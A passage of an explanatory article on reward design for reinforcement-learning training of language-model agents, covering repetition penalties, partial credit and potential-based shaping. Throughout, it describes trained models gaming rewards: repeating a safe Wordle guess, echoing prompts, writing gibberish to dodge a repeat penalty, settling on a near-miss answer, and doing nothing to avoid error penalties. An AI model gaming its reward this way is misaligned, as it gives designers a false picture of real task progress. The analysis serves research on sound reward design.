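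The formula in the "try again" experiments has the same conflict. Liu and colleagues give a reward of γᵗ for a correct answer on attempt t, with γ = 0.5 in their test of reward schedules, so a correct answer on the fifth attempt earns 0.03. If the model gave the same wrong answer on the first four attempts, the penalty subtracts 0.6λ. Five different wrong answers earn 0 and incur no penalty, so they score higher than that late success for any λ above about 0.05.

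### Telling a model to try again

Liu and colleagues first observed that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at correcting itself. They trained a model to answer in a single attempt, then told it "try again" after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed, the model gave the same answer five times. Published models showed a similar loss of variety. The share of different answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with one method, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with another.

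Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent attempts match is

Σ q(y)²

where q(y) is the probability of answer y. A policy that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time matches itself in 82% of pairs. A model that can read its failed attempts need not answer independently, because it can rule out what has already failed.

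The researchers therefore trained models on up to five or ten attempts per problem, with no feedback except a request to try again. The main model had 3 billion parameters and trained with PPO for 200 steps, on 8 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives the share of mathematics problems that each model solved within five attempts:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on one attempt | Trained on five attempts |
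|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2.3% | 53.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |

Training on several attempts helped every model on these problems and usually helped on other subjects too, although the larger Llama model's score fell from 44.5% to 39.8% on one set of factual questions. The "try again" message itself seems to matter, since including it raised peak performance by more than 8% compared with a blank prompt.

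How much the repetition penalty contributes is unknown, because none of the main experiments removes only the penalty. They vary the number of attempts, the feedback and the schedule for rewarding early answers. The share of different answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model learned to explore. But some of that rise may have come from the model getting better at mathematics, since a model that answers correctly on its first attempt has no chance to repeat itself, and its rollout counts as fully varied.

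Even without a penalty, the reward for success should discourage these repeats, because giving an answer already known to be wrong wastes an attempt. A comparison with λ set to zero would show how much the penalty adds.

### Penalising errors that recur during training

The MEDS experiments come closer to isolating a penalty. Liu and colleagues added it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability and drops the KL penalty. Their plain DAPO run therefore serves as the run with the penalty switched off. They also compared ordinary GRPO and GRPO with a bonus for randomness. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, first for a single attempt and then for at least one success in 128 attempts:

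| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with randomness bonus | DAPO | MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 / 75.4 | 45.6 / 74.2 | 44.1 / 73.8 | 46.6 / 80.3 | 52.5 / 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 / 75.7 | 51.9 / 81.4 | 53.6 / 80.3 | 55.6 / 82.9 | 56.5 / 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 / 75.6 | 50.4 / 78.0 | 54.8 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 80.2 | 66.7 / 84.6 |

MEDS has the best average in every row. On a single attempt, it beats DAPO by 5.9 points on the smallest model, 3.6 on Qwen3-8B and 0.9 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 5.9-point lead may partly reflect a poor DAPO run, because DAPO left the smallest model worse than it was before training.

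To test whether the clusters matter, the researchers also put all wrong solutions into a single cluster. The average for one attempt was 55.1%, below DAPO's 55.6%. If every wrong solution in a group loses the same amount, the rewards take only two values, one for right and one for wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the deduction. The two runs should have had essentially the same advantages, so the differences of 0.5 points in their averages and 2.6 points on one competition mostly reflect noise. This makes a lead of 0.9 points on this model weak evidence. The larger leads on the Qwen3 models are more convincing, but the researchers did not repeat this test on them.

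Liu and colleagues also tried other ways of forming the clusters. MEDS normally compares solutions by the scores that the last 14 layers of the network give to the first token of the final answer. They report that every variant with real clusters beat DAPO, but in their figures only the standard version did so on both measures. One variant scored below DAPO with a single attempt, and two scored below it with 128 attempts.

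The clusters are rough. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort wrong solutions into 11 kinds of error, then compared its groups with those from MEDS. The two matched on whether solutions belonged together for 61% of pairs. Putting every solution in one cluster matched Haiku's sorting on 45% of pairs, so putting each solution in its own cluster would have matched on about 55%. Clustering mistakes do limited harm because the penalty falls only on solutions that are already wrong.

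#### The theorem behind the penalty

Liu and colleagues also prove that penalising repeated errors cannot lower the expected task reward, under certain assumptions. They compare the best policy for the original reward r with the best policy for r − λc, where c grows with the number of times an error has occurred. Both policies pay a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The difference in expected task reward is

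Cov(r, w)/E[w], where w = exp(−ηλc)

and η sets how freely the policy may move. The covariance and the average use the policy trained on the original reward. The weight w is smaller for errors that have recurred more often, so the penalty helps if those errors also tend to have lower task rewards.

The proof assumes that a response with a higher repetition count never has a higher task reward. This is easy to accept when correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and only wrong answers are penalized, because the penalty then takes probability away from answers that earn nothing. The assumption fails with partial credit, because a repeated STERN earns 0.7 while a new word earns only 0.39 on average.

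In the earlier calculation with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy settles at 85% repeats without a repetition penalty and 9% with a penalty of 0.4. Average reward before subtracting the penalty falls from 0.65 to 0.42, so the theorem's conclusion fails for letter credit. But if new words win one time in twenty, the chance of winning, which is what the designer cares about, rises from 0.8% to 4.5%.

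The theorem also compares two ideal policies with the repetition counts held fixed. In training, the counts change as the policy changes, and the MEDS runs have no KL penalty. The proof is therefore a reason to try the method, but we can't use it to predict the result of a real run.

### Fewer repeats without more success

Li and Shi tested penalties in a setting where the outcome gave no signal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software, a task it almost never completed. The model lost reward for rerunning a failed command or editing code without testing it, and gained reward for running tests and making edits that a program could verify. In two runs that rewarded only successful repairs, its behaviour barely changed, staying at about 1.5 productive actions per rollout. With the added penalties and rewards, productive actions rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4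 in the other, while repeated failures and untested edits fell toward zero.

The learning signal returned and the model learned from it, but it still repaired no bugs. This resembles Verma's earlier run with credit for commands and edits, except that Li and Shi can show a clear change in behaviour. They acknowledge that part of the rise in productive actions follows directly from rewarding those actions. The fall in penalised actions is better evidence that the penalty worked.

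Li and Shi penalised destructive commands on a set of command-line tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per rollout with the penalty and 3.71 without it. With the penalty, the model also took about 13 productive actions instead of 4, so it hadn't simply stopped acting. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference well within the variation between five runs. A penalty can thus be worth having if the designer wants to prevent the penalised action even when that action does not affect success.

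Li and Shi state that a coding agent, Claude Code, planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper while they directed and reviewed its work by voice. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Penalties that create new faults

Krishnan and Evans describe how one penalty led to another. Their system, Walter, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. A post earned a higher reward if it resembled a successful earlier post by a real user. The model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps, but after step 100 all eight posts in each group were identical and contained little more than the article's title and a link.

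Krishnan and Evans say the model learned that identical posts were safe because they produced no gradient. But without a gradient, a tied group cannot teach the policy to produce more tied groups, so the cause must lie earlier in training. They print the rewards of one group from each stage. The average was 0.36 in both groups, but the standard deviation fell from 0.072 to 0.013, which suggests that training had made the posts more alike without improving their rewards. Their algorithm divides reward differences by the standard deviation, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could still change the policy as much as the larger differences had earlier.

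With the penalty on similar posts, the model stopped producing identical groups but began to repeat phrases within each post, such as "-SpaceX -SpaceX -SpaceX". As penalties for repeated phrases and patterns were added, the model began to echo its prompt, and later the general instructions that came before every task. Copying familiar text was safer than writing anything original, which risked several deductions at once.

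The paper's figures for the total deduction conflict. It lists deductions of 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing, 0.1 for lack of diversity, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for repeated patterns and 0.2 for an empty post. These add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, but the paper gives the maximum as 0.85. It then says that a later correction reduced the maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. That would be a cut of about 70%, in line with the reported 60 to 75%, so the listed deductions are probably the reduced ones. No single post could incur every deduction, because an empty post can't contain repeated phrases.

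As a general remedy, they propose keeping the maximum total penalty below half of a typical positive reward. Their positive rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, so the limit would be 0.4 at most, and the corrected total of 0.85 is still more than twice that. They also rewrote the instructions and varied the prompts, so the smaller penalties may not be the only cause of the improvement.

#### Evading the definition of a repeat

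A penalty applies only to what the code counts as a repeat. Suppose a Wordle reward subtracts 0.4 for any guess that exactly matches an earlier one. After STERN, the agent can avoid the penalty by writing a different nonsense word each turn. If the game rejects those words in a message that the Verifiers scoring function skips, the agent also keeps STERN's 0.7. It then writes gibberish instead of repeating words and is still rewarded for stalling. Treating every invalid guess as a repeat would prevent this.

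The opposite mistake is to penalise useful repeats. On Frozen Lake's slippery ice, an agent often has good reason to repeat a move. A programmer runs the same tests after every change, and a program may need to retry a request after a network fault. In Wordle, by contrast, repeating a word never gives new information. For most tasks, it is better to count an action as a repeat only if nothing relevant has changed since the agent last took it. Li and Shi's rules make this distinction possible because they check both the action and the state before it.

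#### A floor that hides the deduction

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a single problem from a mathematics competition. Another model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer, 117, earned 1. If a solution went round in circles without reaching it, the reward lost 0.3, but it could not fall below zero. For solutions that present an answer in the required format, this gives:

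| Milestones reached | Credit | Reward if the solution loops | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First two | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First three | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| First four | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| All five | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A looping solution that reaches no milestones already earns 0, so the penalty has no effect where the model is weakest. The floor, which keeps rewards from falling below 0, can also remove a useful signal. Without the deduction, four looping solutions that reach zero, one, two and three milestones would earn 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. With it, they all earn 0, so their advantages are zero. If there were no floor, all four would lose the same 0.3 and their advantages would be unchanged by the penalty. The paper's separate deduction of 0.5 for a missing answer box has the same effect on more solutions.

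Clay and colleagues added the loop penalty to stop models from collecting credit by repeating early steps. But their formula already counts each milestone only once, so repeating a step earns no extra credit even without the penalty.

The model solved this problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a reward for the right answer alone, and 92.2% after training with milestone credit and the loop penalty. The gain from partial credit was much larger than in the programming experiments, but it comes from one problem with milestones designed for it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loop penalty from that of the milestones.

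The researchers trained another version of the model to avoid the correct answer, 117, before training it with the milestone reward. Under that reward it never gave 117, but its average reward climbed to about 0.6. The reward for 118, a near miss that counts one solution twice, is exactly 0.6, so the model may have settled on that answer in rollout after rollout. A loop penalty would not apply, because no single rollout would need to repeat anything.

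### Conditions for a sound penalty

Li and Shi propose four conditions for a penalty. One is that it should apply to a specific action that a program can check, not to a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. A penalty for repeating a word in Wordle meets this condition, because a program can compare the new guess with the earlier ones.

The outcome reward should remain the agent's main reason to act. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only a penalty for steps that caused errors, and its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three runs. An agent can avoid such a penalty by attempting nothing, so the penalty can make inaction the better policy, as a penalty for failure can.

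They also recommend pairing the penalty with credit for the acceptable alternative. In the theorem experiment, adding credit to the penalty allowed one run to recover and reach full success, but the other two still collapsed. Adding credit also brings back the dangers of partial credit. If a Wordle agent earns 0.1 for every new word, delaying a win from the third guess to the fourth gains 0.1 and loses only 0.08 in speed bonus, so the agent has a reason to keep guessing new words after it knows the answer.

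Finally, the policy must sometimes produce the acceptable action, and the action must be hard to fake. In one of Li and Shi's tasks, the agent had to read a file and request access before it could write to another file. The untrained agent never read the file, so rewarding that step had no effect, and every method that used only rewards failed. With a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new example.

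Li and Shi also warn against letting a model judge which actions deserve a penalty. They compared a fixed rule with a judge that was a copy of the trained model. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were good ones. Agents trained with the judge never succeeded, while those trained with the rule had an average success rate of 33%. This difference is less decisive than it looks because the standard deviation over the three runs with the rule was 47 percentage points, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

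### Other ways to restore variety

An *entropy bonus* rewards randomness in the policy's choices. Entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

which is zero when the policy always takes one action and highest when it takes all actions equally often. The bonus does not need a definition of a repeat. But a language model can become more random by varying the words around a guess while the guess stays the same. In the MEDS comparison, GRPO with an entropy bonus beat plain GRPO on a single attempt for two of the three models, but it did slightly worse on 128 attempts for all three. If the bonus had produced more varied solutions, the gain should have appeared mainly on 128 attempts. That version adds the bonus to each token's advantage, and other versions may behave differently.

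In games and robotics, designers can instead penalize the agent for returning to an earlier state. This catches loops that a penalty on repeated actions would miss, such as an agent pacing between two tiles with alternating moves. It also discourages necessary backtracking, and may penalize an agent that accidentally slides back to an earlier square on slippery ice. With language models, the full state rarely repeats because each turn adds text to the conversation, so the designer has to decide which parts of the state to compare. In Wordle, that could be the set of words that still fit the clues, which stays the same when the agent repeats a guess.

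Training code can also discard groups whose rewards are all equal and keep sampling until it has enough groups with unequal rewards. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't change the rewards. If a Wordle policy repeats STERN 99% of the time, the code must sample about 13 groups of eight to find a usable one, and nearly all the usable groups contain seven repeats and one new word. The new word usually earns less than the repeats, so discarding tied groups on its own would make the policy repeat itself even more. With a penalty of 0.4 on each repeat, a losing word that earns 0.35 would score higher than the repeats, so the two measures work better together.

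Li and Shi tested resampling on a chain of file operations. With a reward for the outcome alone, 65% of training iterations gave the model no learning signal because every rollout failed equally. Discarding those rollouts and sampling new ones reduced the share to 54% but required 5.6 times as many rollouts. Their combination of penalties and credit for verified steps reduced it to 8% without extra sampling. In the task with the access file, resampling made no difference because the agent never took the step it needed to learn.

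## Can partial credit be given so that repetition earns nothing?

A designer can arrange partial credit so that the agent earns nothing by repeating an action, rather than leaving the credit in place and deducting a penalty for repetition. Animal trainers do this routinely through *shaping*, a term that comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with pigeons and rats. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a disc first feeds it for turning toward the disc. Once the pigeon turns reliably, the trainer stops feeding it for that and waits for a step toward the disc, then for a movement of the head, and finally for a peck.

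In software, the standard for earning partial credit usually doesn't rise. Under letter credit, STERN earns the same 0.7 in the last game of training as in the first, and on the sixth guess as on the second. One well-studied form of credit raises the standard within each rollout and provably doesn't change which policies are best.

### Rewarding the change in a score

The method needs a *potential*, a function Φ that gives each state a score for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

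F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in the score. The agent gains reward when the score rises, loses the same amount when the score falls back, and gets nothing when the score stays the same.

Klassen applies this to the row of positions where an agent could gain reward by pacing back and forth, because each step toward the goal earned a bonus of 3. If successive positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. Each move also carries a penalty of 1, so a step forward and back loses 2 overall, the same as with no bonus.

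Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does every other term in the middle. After T steps only the two ends are left:

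γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where the rollout starts, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank. If the rollout never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The same sum works from any state partway through a rollout, so the best action in each state stays the same too. Klassen adds that the shift applies to every policy. A policy that comes close to the best return under the shaped reward therefore comes equally close under the original one.

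Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus for moving between states can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. If a bonus is not the change in some potential, two routes between the same states must earn different total bonuses. In the simplest case, one route is a loop that earns something and the other is staying put. Someone could then build an environment where the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better, but the agent takes the other one because of its larger bonus.

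The converse concerns all possible environments, so other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular one. A designer who knows the environment can check a specific bonus with the break-even condition.

The proof requires the potential to stay fixed and depend only on the state, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) also notes. If a learned scoring model changes its score for a state between the agent's arrival and departure, the two terms no longer cancel.

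### A Wordle game with a potential

Let Φ be the best letter score that the agent has reached so far in the game, using the Verifiers values. Suppose the answer is STARE and the agent guesses SHORT, STERN, STERN again and then STARE:

| Guess | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus, γ = 1 | Bonus, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| STERN | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.193 |
| STERN again | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.007 |
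| STARE | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The agent earns credit for reaching 0.7 only once. Its second STERN earns nothing at γ = 1 and loses 0.007 at γ = 0.99. This loss exactly cancels what the agent would gain by delaying the final deduction of 0.7 by one turn, which makes the deduction count for 1% less.

A winning guess brings a deduction of 0.7, but so does a loss on the sixth guess, so the agent can't avoid the deduction by losing. This works only if the potential is 0 at the end of every game. If lost games kept their 0.7, the agent would again have to choose on the sixth guess between a safe 0.7 and a gamble on a new word.

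In the earlier calculation with letter credit for every guess, an agent that opened with STERN earned least by winning at once. The potential reverses this. The table counts everything from the second guess onward, with STERN repeated until the win, γ = 1 and the Verifiers speed bonus:

| Outcome | Letter credit for every guess | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Win on guess 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
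| Win on guess 3 | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| Win on guess 6 | 3.97 | 0.47 |
| No win | 3.50 | −0.70 |

A designer could also use the score of the latest guess as the potential. Repeating a word would still earn nothing, as would alternating between a good word and a bad one. But trying a word made of new letters is sometimes a good move, and under this potential it would bring an immediate loss that the agent would recover only later. The best score so far never falls during play, so using it as the potential doesn't discourage such guesses.

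### Why a whole-rollout method gains nothing

The cancellation that removes the reward for repeating also removes the signal that partial credit was meant to supply. Every Wordle game starts with Φ = 0, so the bonuses in every game add up to 0. The four lost games that ended on BREAK, SHORT, CRANE and LIGHT earned four different rewards under ordinary letter credit. With a potential-based bonus they all total 0, so every group-relative advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, just as under the sparse reward.

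Choosing a better potential doesn't help. GRPO compares rollouts that start from the same prompt, so they all have the same Φ(s₀), which drops out of the advantages.

The bonuses can penalize progress if they are computed with one discount factor and summed with another. Training code for language models often adds up rewards without discounting. If the designer computes the bonuses with γ = 0.99, the middle terms of that sum don't quite cancel, and each turn spent at a potential of 0.7 lowers the total by 0.007. A lost game that reached 0.5 on the first guess and 0.7 on the second would total −0.033, while a lost game that never found a letter would total 0. In a group with two games of each kind, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this tiny difference, so the better games get an advantage of −1 and the worse ones +1. Using γ = 1 in the bonus avoids this.

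### Credit for single steps

The bonus can help an algorithm that judges each action separately. PPO can do this with its critic. In its simplest form, the advantage of one action is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward and V is the critic's prediction of future reward. Suppose the critic has learned nothing yet and predicts 0 everywhere. In a lost game, the first STERN then has an advantage of 0.2 and the repeat has an advantage of 0. The algorithm can tell the two guesses apart without a single win.

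A potential-based bonus can speed up learning only while the critic's predictions are poor, which is also when an agent with a sparse reward needs help most. As the critic learns, its prediction for each state comes to include −Φ(s), the total of the bonuses still to come. The potentials then cancel out of the formula, and the advantage is the same as it would be without the bonus.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this exact for Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for each action in each state. After each step, Q-learning corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error

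r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but has Φ(s) added to all its initial estimates for each state s. Suppose γ = 1, there is no ordinary reward, and the first learner's estimates all start at 0. On a step from a state with potential 0.3 to one with potential 0.5, the first learner's error is the bonus, 0.2. The second learner's estimates for those states start at 0.3 and 0.5, so its error is also 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

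Given the same experience, the two learners always make identical corrections to their estimates. Those estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under nearly all the usual rules.

A potential is thus a first guess about how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In an environment without randomness, estimates that start too high keep this growth polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to others. The theorem covers only which policy is best in the end, not how long an agent takes to find it or whether a neural network trained for a limited time finds it at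 all.

### Choosing the potential

The ideal potential is the *optimal value* of each state, meaning the return the best policy would earn from there. Klassen notes that with this choice, every state has an optimal value of 0 under the shaped reward. The best action then has an expected immediate reward of 0 and any worse action has a negative one, so an agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need learning, but a rough estimate may be easy to find.

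For a robot crossing a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ten squares from the goal, the potential is −12.5. In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. There the potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t estimates the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 20, each flag raises the potential by 4. This is partial credit for subgoals, and because the state includes the flags already collected, the agent can't earn credit for the same flag again.

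In Wordle, the best letter score is a crude estimate of the optimal value because it ignores what grey letters reveal. Suppose the agent guesses SHORT and learns that the answer has no O. After it also guesses STERN, it can rule out STORE, which leaves STARE as the likely answer. The letter score would be 0.7 even if both words were still possible.

The Berkeley students behind *Reward and Exploration Strategies for Solving Wordle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared a reward for new letters with a reward for narrowing the list of possible answers. The new-letter reward gave 2 points for each letter newly found to be green and 1 for each newly found to be yellow, less a fixed amount for every guess. In the game above, STERN earns 3 points for new letters the first time, for the green T and the yellow E, and none when the agent repeats it. The other reward was

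(words ruled out by the guess)/(words possible before it)

plus 1 for a win or minus 1 for a wrong guess. A repeated word rules out nothing and earns −1.

On a version of the game with 100 words, the students found that the reward for ruling out words worked better than both the new-letter reward and a sparse reward. Deducting 10 instead of 1 for each wrong guess made the agent much worse.

Neither reward is potential-based, and rewarding the fraction of words ruled out can give more credit for slower progress. Cutting the list from 2,300 words to 23 in one guess earns 0.99, while doing it in two guesses that each remove nine tenths of the list earns 0.9 twice, or 1.8. The deduction of 1 per wrong guess corrects this by reducing the totals to −0.01 for one guess and −0.2 for two. A designer could avoid the problem by using minus the logarithm of the number of possible words as the potential.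 With base-10 logarithms and γ = 1, going from 2,300 words to 23 then earns 2 by either route.

Better credit did not stop the agent from guessing words that the feedback had already ruled out. The agent reached a 100% win rate on the 100-word game after it was given a list showing which words were still possible. On a 500-word game, even an agent first trained to guess only possible words did so just 60% of the time.

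### Letting failed rollouts keep their credit

A designer who wants failed rollouts to earn different totals must let them keep some of their credit. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world. For an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", the agent gets a bonus λ when it completes a smaller task that helps, such as going to the red ball. One classifier detects when a smaller task is complete, and another learns from successful rollouts which smaller tasks are relevant.

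With the circling bicycle in mind, Mirchandani and colleagues let the agent earn the bonus for each small task only once per rollout. If the rollout succeeds, the code subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, adjusted for discounting, so the return is the same as it would have been without them. If the rollout fails, the agent keeps them. They considered subtracting the bonuses from failed rollouts too, which would have preserved the best policies. They decided against it because every failure would then have had a return of zero, which could have undone the gain in learning speed.

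Failures must still earn less than successes, so λ has to be small:

λ < γᴴr/N

Here H is the step limit, r is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment and N is the number of small tasks. One BabyAI room has 36 small tasks and a limit of 128 steps. Success at the limit earns 2, compared with nearly 20 for a quick success. Without discounting, λ must stay below 0.056, and with γ = 0.99 it must stay below about 0.015. These bounds assume the worst case, in which a failing agent completes all 36 tasks. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that designers who know more about the environment can use a larger bonus.

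PPO agents trained with ELLA learned faster than agents trained without its bonus on most of the six kinds of instruction tested, with three runs each. The gain was larger in two rooms, where rewards were harder to find, than in one. The bonus made no difference when going to an object was already most of the task. It helped little on a set of more than 1.5 million compound instructions, because the agent rarely saw the same instruction twice and so couldn't learn which small tasks were relevant.

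The Verifiers reward for Wordle also ranks every win above every loss, yet an agent that seldom wins by trying new words could still get more reward by repeating STERN. Ranking every success above every failure limits how much an agent can gain by playing safe, but the agent can still gain from it when success is uncertain.

### Progress credit for language-model agents

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use potentials to train language models that operate software. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. A program decides whether the agent has succeeded by running a set of checks on the final state. Ma and colleagues run the same checks after every turn and use the share that pass as the potential. With R as 1 for success and 0 for failure, a rollout scores

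S = R + c(Φ_T − Φ₀)

where c = 0.5, Φ₀ is 0 and Φ_T is the share of checks that pass at the end. They deliberately do not reset the potential to 0 at the end, so two failed rollouts can have different scores.

Suppose there are three checks. One agent reads the list of alarms, stops and scores 0. Another reads the list, changes the wake-up time and switches off the alarm labelled Gym, but forgets the one labelled Work. It passes two checks and scores 0.33. Under a sparse reward, both would score 0. An agent that switched Gym off, on and off again would gain nothing extra, because undoing a check subtracts as much as passing it added.

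ProCredit then sums two advantages for each turn. One is the ordinary group-relative advantage, computed from S. The other is the reward still to come, counting from that turn, minus its average over all turns in the group. In the example, the reward still to come is 0.33 when the agent reads the list, 0.33 when it changes the time and 0.17 when it switches off Gym. A turn that makes progress therefore gets more credit than the next turn, by exactly the amount of progress it made.

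The table gives the share of tasks completed on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. The first number in each pair is for 168 tasks with applications the model had trained on, and the second is for 417 tasks that include unfamiliar ones. All are averages over three training runs:

| Model size | GRPO, outcome only | Best outcome-only method | GRPO with final progress added | ProCredit |
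|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 / 46.5 | 67.5 / 49.1 | 65.4 / 47.8 | 71.5 / 53.0 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 / 60.8 | 77.0 / 63.1 | 74.8 / 62.2 | 78.2 / 63.9 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 / 66.7 | 78.5 / 66.7 | 76.4 / 65.1 | 78.7 / 68.1 |

Adding final progress to the score beat plain GRPO in four of the six comparisons, by at most 2 points, and lost in the other two. This credit gives failed rollouts different scores when they make different amounts of progress, so its small effect suggests that groups of failures with tied scores were not the main obstacle here. Even the smallest model already completed 18% of the familiar tasks before reinforcement learning.

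Crediting the progress to individual turns helped more. ProCredit beat the version with final progress alone in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.1 points, although both gave each rollout the same score. Its lead over the best outcome-only method was about 4 points for the smallest model, but for the larger two it was only 0.2 to 1.4 points, within the variation between runs. On ToolSandbox, a second environment, it led GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, less than a single one of the 21 test tasks is worth.

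These results are about completing tasks, and the method can still give credit for useless repetition. In the example, reading the list of alarms changes nothing and earns no reward, yet that turn gets the same 0.33 credit as the turn that changes the time. If the agent had read the list five times first, all five readings would have received the same credit. Discounting would give the earlier readings less, but when Ma and colleagues tried it, the agents took fewer turns and failed more of the hard tasks.

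Keeping the final progress also weakens the theorem's guarantee. Ma and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if the task is solvable, but this holds only if "solvable" means solvable with certainty. Suppose an agent has passed half the checks and could try one more operation, which completes the task with probability p and otherwise undoes all its work. Stopping scores 0.25. Trying scores 1.5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is worth doing only if p is above one in six. If the reward depended only on the outcome, trying would be worth doing whenever p is above zero.

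The share of checks passed also gives no credit for gathering information, even when the agent can't act without it. In Wordle, every guess before the last is an attempt to gather information, so a potential for Wordle has to score what the agent knows. The Delta correction for reasoning steps relies on the same cancellation, but it needs no score for states because it uses the scores of the steps.

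### Tests on running robots

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary and potential-based credit more directly. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed under three sets of rewards. The first rewarded matching the speed and moving smoothly. The second added ordinary credit at every step for an upright body, a good height and well-placed joints. The third instead added potential-based credit, given only for improvement in those three measures.

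After ten runs of each, robots trained with the three rewards reached similar performance. Those trained with the potential-based bonus learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher on the basic reward. Their results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary credit and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. Both kinds of credit corrected an odd gait with the legs turned inward.

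With ordinary credit, the robots quickly raised the three posture scores close to their maximum but ended slightly lower on the basic reward than robots without extra credit. This is a mild version of the problem of repeated safe actions, because a robot can collect posture credit at every step however badly it runs. Jeon and colleagues found that the main benefit of potential-based credit was easier tuning, because changing its size did much less harm than changing the size of ordinary credit.

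The theorem requires the bonus to use the same discount as the training algorithm, but the experiments behind these results did not meet that requirement. The algorithm discounted rewards with γ = 0.99. A bonus with the same discount made learning unstable, so the researchers computed it with γ = 1. The discounted form can punish progress. If a posture score rises from 0.995 to 1, the bonus is 0.99 × 1 − 0.995 = −0.005.

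Computing the bonus with γ = 1 departs only slightly from a correct potential-based bonus. It has the same effect as adding ordinary credit of (1 − γ)Φ to the correct bonus at every step, where γ is the agent's actual discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the addition is one hundredth of the ordinary credit.

Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman report a much larger benefit in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020). They built a potential from videos of people running, using the positions of key body parts at regular intervals. After 12 hours of training, their simulated runner ran twice as fast as one trained without the potential.

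The two results are compatible because a potential can help only if it adds information the agent doesn't already get from its reward. The humanoid's basic reward already depended at every step on how well it matched the commanded speed, while the videos provided an example of how to run. Jeon and colleagues say that the speed-up in this earlier work depends heavily on the quality of the reference movements.

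### A potential that taught an agent to do nothing

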